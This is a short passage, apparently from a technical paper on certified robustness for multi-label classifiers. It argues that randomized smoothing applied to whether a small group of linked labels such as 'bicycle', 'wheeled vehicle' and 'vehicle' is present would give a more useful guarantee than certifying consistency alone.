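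Certifying that a small group of linked labels is correct would be more useful than certifying consistency alone. A consistency certificate would add little, because a system that rejects or repairs every forbidden output already guarantees consistency, and a consistent output can still be false. A defender could, for example, apply smoothing to the single yes-or-no question of whether "bicycle", "wheeled vehicle" and "vehicle" are all present. Changes elsewhere in the output would not affect the answer, so this would avoid the problem that defeats smoothing of a complete label map. The guarantee would still cover only small perturbations, and the defender would have to choose in advance which groups of labels matter.
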